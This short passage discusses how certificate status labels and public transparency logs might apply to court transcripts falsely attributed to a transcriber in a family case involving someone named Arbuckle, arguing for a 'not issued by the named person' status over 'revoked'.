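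A changeable certificate status wouldn't have warned anyone about Arbuckle's transcripts at first, because the transcriber didn't know they existed. She might have learned of them by searching a public log for her own name, as website owners can use such logs to find certificates they never requested. In a family case, the log could hold her name and a protected digest without revealing the transcript.

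Even after she denied preparing the transcripts, "revoked" would have been the wrong status, because it implies that she had once certified them. "Not issued by the named person" would be accurate. The court would also have good reason to keep the false transcripts under that label, because showing the 39 discrepancies requires comparing what Arbuckle filed with the independent version.
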